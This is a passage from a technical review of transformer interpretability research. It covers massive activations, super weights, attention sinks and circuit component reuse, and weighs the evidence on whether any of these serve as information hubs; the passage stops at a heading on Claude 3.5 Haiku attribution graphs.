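The last row matters most. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. That variation is hundreds of times the size of a typical activation, so it could have carried information about the text. But replacing the activation with a constant did not hurt performance on these tests. The model needs the activation to be present, but doesn't seem to need it to vary with the input.

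### Super weights

A super weight is an edge rather than a node. In Llama-7B, it connects neuron 7003 of the third MLP block to channel 3968 of the residual stream. When Yu, Wang and colleagues set this weight to zero in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than the super weight, left accuracy at 69.2%.

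Super weights help create massive activations. The super weights that Yu and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B and 13B write to channels 2533 and 4743, where Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B shrank the massive activation by 75%.

When Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the massive activation, accuracy rose to about 50%, which recovered 42% of the loss. The true recovery may be smaller, because on two of the seven tests the listed accuracy after restoration equals the original to two decimal places, even though perplexity was still above 700. Those two entries may be copying errors, and the other five tests give a recovery of 31%. With or without those two tests, most of the damage must have another cause, probably that the weight acts at every token and not only at the one with the massive activation.

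Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity rose at least 370-fold in each. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights instead, with no effect. This test can't support their conclusion that the phenomenon isn't universal, because Yu and colleagues find super weights by the spikes they cause, and the one in Llama-7B isn't the model's largest weight.

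### How a massive activation forms

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed massive activations through the whole depth of several models. They count the attention heads of a layer as one block and its MLP as another, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. Its massive activations have a short life history:

1. Block 4, the MLP of the second layer, writes extreme values into a few channels at certain tokens.
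2. The next 57 blocks leave these values in place. What they add to the same channels is typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller.
3. Block 62, the MLP of the second-to-last layer, writes values of about the same size and the opposite sign, which brings the channels back to normal.

Massive activations depend on the residual stream to spread to later layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in networks without residual connections, they still emerge in early layers but mostly fail to spread.

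An MLP can produce such extreme values in one step because the neurons in Llama-type models multiply two sums. Let h be the normalised residual stream at one token. Neuron i reads it with two sets of weights, gᵢ and uᵢ, and its activation is

zᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·h) × (uᵢ·h), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For large positive x, SiLU(x) is almost equal to x. The activation is then a product of two sums that both grow with h, so doubling h quadruples it. If wₖᵢ is the weight from neuron i to channel k, the block adds to that channel

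yₖ ≈ Σᵢ wₖᵢ (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h) ≈ λₖ (s·h)²

The second approximation holds only for the channels with massive activations. For these channels, a single unit vector s accounts for nearly the whole sum, and the factor λₖ is exceptionally large. Normalisation gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of channels (4,096 in this model), so (s·h)² is 1 on average when h points in a random direction and 4,096 when h points exactly along s. The block therefore has little effect on most tokens but greatly amplifies the few that line up with s. The affected channels spike together and in fixed proportions because s is nearly the same for all of them.

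The first token aligns with s almost regardless of which token it is. It can attend only to itself, so the early attention heads apply the same linear transformation to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in the vocabularies of seven models as the first token, and more than 98% developed massive activations.

The formula needs a correction for other models. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models and found that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged in only one of them. Their own explanation doesn't require SiLU to behave this way. Suppose one channel of h has a large value x. Each neuron's SiLU then passes its input on if it is positive and outputs roughly zero if it is negative, and the block's output still grows with x².

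In LLaMA-3.2-1B, channel 894 determines whether massive activations appear. In one example it had a value of 8.8 at the first token, while all the other channels were below 2. Mao and colleagues tested the channel's role by feeding the block random numbers. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number to channel 894, but not when they moved it to channel 0 or 1742.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, located the layer where massive activations emerge in each of ten models. It was always between the second and the seventh, and in Qwen3-8B it was the seventh, which agrees with Sun, Canziani and colleagues. But the title is too strong, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two such layers in Qwen2.5 7B. When Shi and colleagues removed the responsible MLP from Qwen3-4B, massive activations also still appeared in the middle layers,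 although they faded in later ones.

### Normalisation makes the vector constant

Before each attention or MLP block reads the residual stream, most current models rescale it. Leaving out some learned factors, the operation is

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations at the first token average 2,557 and −1,507, and they make up nearly all of the length. After normalisation they are about 55 and −32, while an ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. If both massive values doubled, they would still come out as 55 and −32. Only their ratio matters, and the MLP that creates them keeps the ratio almost fixed.

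The next block therefore receives practically the same vector whatever the first word is. Shi and colleagues confirmed this in Qwen3-4B, which doesn't put a special start token before the text. Once the massive activation had emerged, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for all their inputs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe such vectors as implicit parameters, meaning they work like weights stored in the residual stream.

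This also explains why zeroing the massive values is so destructive. Zeroing them makes ‖h‖ far smaller, so normalisation makes all the token's other values much larger than they ever were during training.

If massive activations are stored parameters, giving the model real parameters for the same job should make them unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which every attention head had one extra learned key and value that didn't depend on the text. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations.

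### Models without massive activations

Massive activations usually occur at the same tokens as attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether the two have to occur together by training Llama-type models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changing one design choice at a time. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to 10 billion. Their sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which one token in the first half of a 64-token text gets more than 30% of the attention on average.

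| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: normalisation before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalisation before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation after each block, and of queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Each head's output scaled by a gate that depends on the input | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
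| Standard, trained only on predictions from position 1,024 on | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

In the standard pre-norm design, nothing limits what a block can add to the residual stream. Normalising the block's output as well imposes a limit, and the extreme values shrink while the sinks remain. DynamicTanh squashes each value separately, so a huge value in one channel can't suppress the others, and producing one has no benefit. These designs all replace the pre-norm arrangement with something else, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model has no normalisation at all.

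The last row shows the reverse separation, with fewer sinks and activations ten times as large. It is weaker evidence than the other rows because the sink ratio was measured on texts of 64 tokens, and the training loss excluded the model's predictions at those positions.

A model can therefore predict text just as well after losing its massive activations, its attention sinks or both. Perplexity is a coarse measure, and the study didn't test tasks that combine several abilities, which the loss of a connective core should impair most. Still, if these models had lost their main channel of internal communication, their perplexity would probably have changed.

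### An explanation from training

None of this says why training should produce massive activations in the first place. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the gradients, the error signals that run backwards through the network during training. The signal that arrives at the value vector of token s is

∇vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

where aₜₛ is the attention that token t pays to token s, and gₜ is the error signal at the output of the head at t. If hundreds of later tokens attend to the first one, their signals pile up there. But normalisation weakens the signal passing back through it, roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the vector. A vector 100 times as long lets through about a hundredth of the signal. Massive activations would then be a kind of shield that keeps training stable.

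To test this, Chen and Yao added another way to shrink the signal by multiplying each value vector v by ‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + C). This hardly affects long vectors but weakens short ones, which sink tokens tend to have. The sinks remained and the activations at the first token became smaller, as the explanation predicts. However, the change also slightly alters the forward computation, and the two models had only about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters.

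Shi and colleagues argue the opposite, that massive activations cause the sinks. Both views could be right, because sinks could cause massive activations to develop during training, and the finished model could then rely on those activations to produce its sinks.

### Are they hubs?

A hub must carry content that varies with the input, and the channel that holds a massive activation fails this test. It could easily be mistaken for a hub in a graph of a language model's weights, because every later block can read it and damage to it is catastrophic. The neuron that a super weight connects to this channel is an even weaker candidate, because if one edge carries most of its outgoing strength, the neuron has only one important connection and doesn't link modules.

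Vision transformers provide a closer comparison with a workspace. Some of them have registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. The researchers who introduced registers suggested that they collect information about the whole image, as a connective core would. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in the four models, so the registers work as constants too, at least for classifying photographs.

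Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a model can also learn to work without the constant. From the layer where massive activations emerge onward, they blanked out everything the attention heads read from the first token. This cut Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on five tests from 64.4% to 37.9%. Fine-tuning the model with the same blanking in place raised it to 62.2%. Fine-tuning may have moved the constant to another token, but the fine-tuned model evidently didn't need anything that only the first token could supply.

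Outlier features are harder to dismiss than massive activations because they are large at many tokens, not just one or two, and so could carry far more varying content. Setting each outlier channel to its average, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did for massive activations, would show how much of the damage from removing the channel comes from losing that content.

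## Attention sinks as hub tokens

Attention sinks are easiest to see in a graph whose nodes are the tokens of a text. In many attention heads, one token (usually the first) receives more attention than all the others combined, which makes it the most prominent hub in the graph. Massive activations usually occur at these sink tokens. Whether a sink could belong to a connective core depends on what information the other tokens get from it.

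### The attention graph and TokenRank

For one head and one text of N tokens, the edge from token i to token j has the weight aᵢⱼ, the share of i's attention that goes to j. Each token's shares sum to one, so every node has the same out-strength. The in-strength of token j is the total attention it receives:

sⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

The average in-strength is always 1, because N tokens each give out one unit of attention.

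These edges point against the flow of information. If i attends to j, the head copies something from j to i, so a token with high in-strength sends information to many others but doesn't necessarily receive any. In an ordinary language model, the first token of a text can attend only to itself, so attention can carry information from it to later tokens but never from them to it. In terms of information, the first token is therefore a source, although it is called an "attention sink". Guangxuan Xiao, who coined that term, explains in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* (2025) that it comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node with no outgoing edges.

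In-strength counts only direct attention. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, also count indirect attention, using the method by which Google's PageRank ranks web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at a random token and moves from token i to token j with probability aᵢⱼ. After one step, the chance of finding the walker at j is sⱼ/N, so in-strength is the one-step version of the measure. After many steps the chances usually settle at fixed values πⱼ, which Erel and colleagues call TokenRank. To guarantee a single solution, they let the walker jump to a random token with a small probability 1 − α:

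πⱼ = (1 − α)/N + α Σᵢ πᵢ aᵢⱼ

In one example, the token with the highest in-strength gives most of its attention to a second token, which gives most of its attention to a third. The third token has the highest TokenRank.

Erel and colleagues tested TokenRank on vision transformers by blocking attention to the most important image patches, one after another. The DINOv2 models kept an average of 0.64 of their accuracy when the patches were chosen by TokenRank, 0.71 when they were chosen by in-strength and 0.89 when they were chosen at random. In the plain vision transformers, TokenRank was barely better than in-strength (0.26 against 0.27). The researchers never blocked the class token, which summarises the image, or the registers, because accuracy collapses without them, so the test leaves out some of the most likely sinks. A head also applies its attention matrix only once per pass, so a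 walk of many steps doesn't trace a route that information takes through the model.

### The causal mask favours the first token

In most language models, a causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Suppose that each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Token i then gives 1/i to each of them, and the in-strength of token j is 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/N. For a text of 100 tokens, this gives the following values:

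| Measure under even attention | First token | Last token | Any token, without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-strength | 5.19 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average attention from the tokens that can see it | 0.052 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| TokenRank with a 15% chance of a random jump | 0.47 | 0.0015 | 0.01 |

The first token looks like a hub by every measure, although no token attends to it more than to any other token it can attend to. TokenRank exaggerates the effect most, because a walker that reaches the first token can leave only by a random jump. Without jumps, the first token would have a TokenRank of 1 and all the others 0.

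A null model therefore has to keep to the mask. One way is to shuffle each token's attention shares among the positions it can attend to. Averaged over many shuffles, each token's in-strength is the same as under even attention, and the spread across shuffles shows how large an excess must be to count as unusual.

Ignoring the causal mask can make attention sinks seem stronger than they are. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, measure the average attention that later tokens pay to the first one. For texts of 160 tokens, they take even attention to be 1/160, so a measured value of 0.5 is 80 times that baseline. But the mask limits each token to itself and earlier tokens, which raises the baseline to 0.029 and makes 0.5 only about 17 times as high.

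A threshold can also be too strict. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token whose in-strength is more than some large multiple of the average, such as 1,000 times. But in-strength averages 1 and cannot exceed the number of tokens in the text, so at that threshold no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could qualify.

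### How strong real sinks are

Attention sinks in trained models are far stronger than the mask alone would produce. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured each head's average attention to the first token in texts of 64 tokens. Even attention would give an average of 0.074, and they counted a head as having a sink if its average was above 0.3. By this standard, 77% of heads in GPT2-XL had a sink, as did 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B.

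*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter threshold of 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 46% of heads exceeded it, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. At least 63% of all attention in the largest model must therefore have gone to the first token. Su and colleagues report that the first token is often the top target in 98% of heads, but this is weaker evidence, because the first token would have the highest in-strength in every head even if attention were spread evenly.

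Sinks develop during training. In a model with about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues saw them appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and by the end 18% of heads had one. With too little training data, none appeared. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, sinks formed more often at the second token (14% of heads) than at the first (2%).

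The first token's meaning has little effect on whether it becomes a sink. LLaMA3-8B still had sinks in 91% of its heads when the text was a string of random tokens. The sinks vanished when the text was one token repeated 64 times, because every position then had the same hidden state. GPT2-XL, which adds position information to the token embeddings, kept most of its sinks on repeated text.

### Much attention, little content

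A head's output at token i is an average of value vectors, weighted by attention:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose a sink receives 0.8 of the attention and its value vector has length 0.05, while the other tokens share the remaining 0.2 and have value vectors of length 1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The others together contribute a vector of length up to 0.2, which they reach if their value vectors all point the same way. Twenty other tokens with equal shares and value vectors at right angles to each other would contribute 0.045, about as much as the sink.

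Real sinks often have such short value vectors. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B were much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, a marker at the beginning of the text. Of the tokens they plotted, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

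Multiplying each edge weight by the length of the value vector, aᵢⱼ‖vⱼ‖, gives a better graph of what a head transmits. The graph still wouldn't show whether that content varies from text to text.

### Softmax has to put its weight somewhere

The simplest explanation for sinks is that a head's attention weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to copy. The head can then put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to its output.

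Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that this can make a sink unavoidable. In his task, a model must output zero at every position except that of a special trigger token, where it must output the average of all tokens up to that point, excluding the start token. If an ordinary token received substantial attention where the output should be zero, its value vector would have to be close to zero, and the model couldn't include the token's content in the average at the trigger. Only the start token avoids this conflict, because the average excludes it. As the error of a single attention layer approaches zero, its attention to the start token must therefore approach 1 at every position except the trigger. With several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position.

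Ran-Milo also constructs a layer that solves the task without a sink. It uses ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero because they don't have to sum to one. The proof concerns one artificial task, so it doesn't show why any particular head in a language model has a sink.

Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. The first token was no longer a sink, and 73% of heads had a sink at the extra key instead, while the model's prediction error hardly changed. This is strong evidence that a sink doesn't need content, because the extra key could add nothing to the head's output. When they fixed its value at a long vector instead, the first token became the sink again. Models with up to a billion parameters had no sinks when they used unnormalised sigmoid attention, whose weights don't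 have to sum to one.

This also explains why deleting a sink does so much damage. To save memory during long conversations, Xiao and colleagues discarded the oldest tokens, and the models began to produce nonsense. MIT HAN Lab reports that keeping just the first four tokens along with the most recent ones gave stable predictions over 4 million tokens. In the example above, deleting the sink would multiply every other token's share by five, so the head would add a large vector instead of almost nothing. The damage comes from amplifying the other tokens, so it can occur even if the sink held no information.

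### Sinks and over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that so many heads are inactive because attention sinks limit over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and repeated averaging can make all the tokens alike. If a sink receives 80% of the attention in each of two layers, a route that passes between other tokens in both layers has a weight of at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Deeper models and longer texts allow more mixing, so they should have stronger sinks.

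Three results support this account, but none is conclusive:

- Changing one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the other tokens more when the start token was missing. But removing the start token also gives the model an unfamiliar input. In a smaller model that always had a start token in training, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.
- Models with 120 million parameters had almost no sinks if they trained on texts of 128 tokens, and many more if the texts were longer. The total amount of training text was the same, and the models reached similar errors. This is the best of the three results, although longer texts may also give heads more occasions to do nothing.
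- Larger Llama 3.1 models had more sinks. Gu and colleagues compared five families of models, however, and found a clear increase with size in only one of them.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that sinks reduce mixing among the other tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between those tokens and the sink. It also reports that removing the sink's value vector can bring sinks back in a model whose massive activations have been suppressed. This fits the idea that a sink's function is to prevent communication, because a sink without a value vector can't transmit anything.

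Over-mixing and the softmax constraint are compatible explanations. Over-mixing would explain why a head does nothing, and the constraint would explain why it needs a sink to do so. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest another function, biasing individual heads towards short-range connections. In all three explanations, the sink helps control what a head copies from other tokens rather than relaying their content.

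### Catch, tag and release

A sink could carry some content if it marked the tokens that attend to it. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that a group of tokens attends to the sink, the head tags them by adding the same vector to each, and later layers use the tag to identify the group.

In Phi-3 Medium, for example, one head in layer 3 had two sinks. The head's outputs formed two clusters according to which sink each token attended to, and similar clusters were visible in layer 17. This shows that the tag could survive into later layers, but not that those layers used it. A more direct test would swap the tags of two groups of tokens and check whether the model confuses the groups.

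The evidence from pruning is also indirect. Zhang and colleagues removed half the weights of Phi-3 Medium by three methods, one of which preserves the patterns that create sinks. Without worked examples, all three pruned models scored about the same on an exam, but the one that kept its sinks improved more when given up to five examples. Its ability to separate the examples may explain this, but the pruning methods also differ in other ways.

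Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that averaging the numbers after a separator requires this mechanism, but their theorem shows only that one particular choice of weights computes the average this way. Other solutions may exist. In that solution, the tag indicates only that a number comes after the separator. With two sinks, a tag of this kind would carry at most one bit per token. They also limit their proposal to sinks that appear later in a text, and accept that the first token probably serves to switch attention heads off.

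Sinks later in the sequence are better candidates for hubs, because they can attend to earlier tokens before later tokens attend to them. A full stop, for example, could gather information about its sentence and pass it on. Showing this would require changing the sentence and testing whether the change reaches later tokens through the full stop.

### Broadcasting sinks in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no causal mask, so any patch can both gather information from all the others and broadcast information to them. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink in these models. Sinks that switch a head off have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Broadcast sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector, in different amounts, to every patch. In DINOv2, sinks that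 switch a head off occurred mostly in early and middle layers, and broadcast sinks mostly in deeper ones.

Changing the sinks' values confirmed the difference. Setting an "off" sink's value to zero had little effect on the final representations, but zeroing a broadcast sink's value changed them substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with its value from a different image did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary patch's value. The value a sink broadcasts is therefore largely the same for every image, as it was for the registers that Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced with averages.

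A sink can carry content when the task requires it. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to copy information from one selected token to all the others. The selected token became a sink with a value vector of ordinary length, and its content varied with the input. Transformers can therefore learn to form a broadcasting hub, but the sinks tested in DINOv2 mostly don't act as one.

### Gates and learned scalars

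If most sinks exist to switch heads off, a model with another way to do this, such as gated attention (an input-dependent gate on each head's output), should have fewer of them. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues found that such a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a 15-billion-parameter model. A gate shared by all heads left it at 30.1%, which suggests that heads need to switch off separately. The gated model also did better on texts longer than those it had trained on, scoring 58.8 on a 128,000-token test, against 31.7 for the ungated model. Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the drop in first-token attention in their own models, but these had only about a million parameters.

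OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have a learned scalar b in each head's softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(zᵢₘ))

Here zᵢⱼ is token i's attention score for token j. The shares now sum to less than one. If exp(b) is nine times the sum of the other terms, the tokens together receive 10% of the attention. MIT HAN Lab compares the scalar with its earlier solution, a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. The sink token can respond differently to different queries but uses more parameters.

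These designs complicate the attention graph. With a learned scalar, nodes no longer have equal out-strength, and a head can be inactive without any token looking like a hub. Kimi K3 combines gated attention with linear layers, which store the text in a fixed-size memory. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers are linear, so only the other 24 have softmax shares to use as edges.

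Removing one kind of sink can also create another. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a gate, "off" sinks disappeared, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. They then added a global pathway and a penalty. In each layer, the pathway collects a weighted average of all patches and returns it to each patch. The penalty discourages sending the same vector to all patches through attention. Together, these changes cut broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image. The model was slightly better than the standard one at labelling the parts of images and about equal at classifying whole images. With the pathway and penalty but no gate, it was worse at both.

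The pathway gathers and broadcasts information as a workspace should, but it is part of the architecture. Replacing its contents with those from another image would show whether the trained vision model uses it to carry more than a constant. Fesser and colleagues tried this kind of replacement only in the small copying task, where the output changed as expected.

### Sinks in graph transformers

Softmax alone doesn't produce sinks. Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, studied transformers that predict a property of molecules, with atoms as nodes. These transformers have no causal mask, so if attention were spread evenly, each atom in a typical 23-atom molecule would receive 1/23 of it. Bismuth counted an atom as a sink in a head if it received more than 0.3 of the attention, about seven times the even share. The sink rate is the largest share of heads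 in any one layer that have the same atom as a sink.

The GRIT model had a sink rate of only 0.09. It uses softmax, but its attention scores level off as the vectors they are computed from get longer. Replacing its scoring formula with the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ of ordinary transformers raised the rate to 0.68. A dot product grows with the length of an atom's vector, so one atom with a long vector can attract attention from all the others. Doubling the length of one atom's vector made it a sink in up to 39% of heads with dot-product scoring, but in at most 0.2% with GRIT's formula.

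The replacement also raised the model's error from 0.064 to 0.373. To check whether poor learning had caused the sinks, Bismuth removed the information about molecular structure from both versions, which made their errors almost identical. The sink rate was still 0.53 with dot products and 0.21 with GRIT's scoring.

Bismuth then removed all attention to the most-attended atom and, separately, to a random atom, and compared the resulting errors. In the dot-product models, the error was 1.00 to 1.22 times as large for the most-attended atom as for the random one, so the sink mattered little more than any other atom. In GRIT the ratio was about 2.1, although GRIT rarely had sinks.

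GRIT's scoring may not be the only reason for this difference. The version of GRIT without structural information had a ratio of only 1.17, so the most-attended atom may matter only in an accurate model. One dot-product model, GraphGPS, was nearly as accurate as GRIT and had a ratio of 1.01, but it also passes information along chemical bonds, which could make up for the lost attention. When it didn't pass information along bonds, its ratio was still only 1.11, though its error was three times GRIT's.

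## Components shared across circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections in a network that accounts for one behaviour, such as adding two numbers. Researchers find circuits by changing a model's internal activity and observing the effect, so circuits are better evidence of influence than graphs of attention or correlation. An attention head that appears in the circuits for many behaviours is a candidate hub.

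### How researchers trace a circuit

The simplest method is ablation, in which the researcher removes a component's output and measures how much the answer, or the output of a later component, changes. Replacing the output with zero can exaggerate the effect, as it may have done for Zheng and colleagues' hub channels.

Activation patching avoids this problem. It uses two prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. The researcher records a component's output on one prompt, inserts it while the model processes the other, and measures how far the answer shifts. If the component's output doesn't depend on the detail, it is nearly the same on both prompts, so patching has little effect.

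Patching a head shows that it matters, but not which later components pass on its effect. Path patching isolates the edge from one component (the sender) to another (the receiver):

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every output.
2. Run it on the first prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the second. Let the receiver recompute its output, but hold the other later components at their recorded values.
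3. Run it on the first prompt once more, inserting only the receiver's new output. The change in the answer is the effect of that edge.

Patching every component separately takes many runs. Attribution methods use a gradient to estimate all the effects at once, as Han and colleagues did for neurons. The gradient can be close to zero at one point even if the component matters, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages it over several points between the two prompts.

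### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) uses path patching to compare the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. In the first task, a sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model must complete it with the other name. In the second, called Colored Objects, the model reads a list of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them.

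In both circuits, early heads detect a repeated word, and late "mover" heads copy the answer from the text. The middle steps differ. In the name task, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three other heads direct the mover heads to the object the question is about. Of the 32 heads, 25 (78%) belonged to both circuits.

GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours, but it was correct only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%. It rose to 93.7% when they also did this to a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

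The higher accuracy was expected, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide where the inhibition heads should attend. But changing these heads also made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours and contribute about three times as much to the right answer, so the connection between the two groups of heads works in both tasks.

### How much overlap is due to chance?

The 32 heads in the two GPT-2 Medium circuits seem to consist of 25 shared heads, four found only in the name circuit and three found only in the Colored Objects circuit. The circuits would then have 29 and 28 heads. Two circuits of those sizes drawn at random from the model's 384 heads would share 29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1 heads on average.

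Heads are more likely to recur by chance when researchers compare many circuits. In ten random circuits of 20 heads each from GPT-2 Medium, about five heads would appear in three or more circuits, but a head would hardly ever appear in five. Important heads also tend to be in certain layers, which increases chance overlap. If the 20 heads in each of two circuits are chosen at random from the same eight layers, the expected overlap triples to about three heads. A good null model should therefore match the circuits' sizes and the layers and types of their components.

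Another useful baseline is a task with little in common with the first two. Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit for a task in which the model reads that a war began in, say, 1732 and must complete the year it ended with a later number. They describe this circuit's overlap with the other circuits as very low, at 22% for Colored Objects. But half of its 18 components are MLP blocks, which could not overlap because the search for the Colored Objects circuit covered only heads. Four of the other nine components, all heads, are also in the Colored Objects circuit, about six times as many as chance predicts. Three of those four are induction heads, which are useful whenever a text contains a repeated pattern.

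Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, are another generic component. Many tasks need this simple operation, so these heads can appear in many circuits without connecting specialised modules to each other.

Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, make it harder to count the components that circuits share. If a researcher ablates the main head, its backup may become active and enter the circuit, even though it contributes little in the intact model. The backup can also hide the main head's importance, so that the search leaves the main head out. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) cites such redundancy as a reason why searches on related tasks return different sets of heads. The sets still overlapped, and the shared heads affected the model's behaviour across tasks.

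Exact overlap may also be lower in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the name and colour tasks in two larger versions of GPT-2. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several name-task heads in GPT-2 XL worked as mover heads in both tasks. A function can therefore recur across tasks without any single head becoming a hub.

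### Reuse over many tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced circuits for six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition, logic, the name task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples. They repeated the procedure with single MLP neurons in place of whole heads and MLP blocks. These are the results with EAP-IG:

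| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Components shared by two tasks, as a share of those in either circuit | 56% | Near zero for most pairs |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Ablating the addition circuit, for example, tended to reduce performance on the science questions about as much as ablating the circuit for those questions did. Li and Subramani got a similar result when they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros. Heads and MLP blocks therefore seem to be widely shared, while neurons are more specialised, as Han and colleagues also found.

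Much of the 56% reflects the size of the components. MLP blocks are few and large, and attribution methods tend to rank them highly. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 23. Suppose 22 of these are MLP blocks, which is roughly the proportion reported for the Gemma circuits. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two such circuits must share at least 18. The random controls for this model are also doubtful, because a control set should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit but none of the same ones, and too few blocks are left.

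The components common to all six tasks seem to be general-purpose. The 17 in Llama-3.2-3B were 14 of its 28 MLP blocks and only three of its 672 attention heads. One head has an attention sink at the start of the text. The other two attend to the relevant tokens in every task, which makes them the most interesting candidates for hubs, but a head that finds relevant tokens does not necessarily connect modules.

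Which components a circuit includes also depends heavily on the attribution method. When Li and Subramani used a second method, the resulting circuit for a task shared only 23% of its components with the EAP-IG circuit for the same task. This was less than the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. A hub that appears under only one method may be an artifact of how that method assigns importance.

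*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found more specialisation by looking only at heads whose outputs represent the task in words. On average, 73% of a task's heads of this type were the same for two styles of prompt. Similar tasks shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. The paper warns that a head used in two tasks may produce a different output in each.

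### Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

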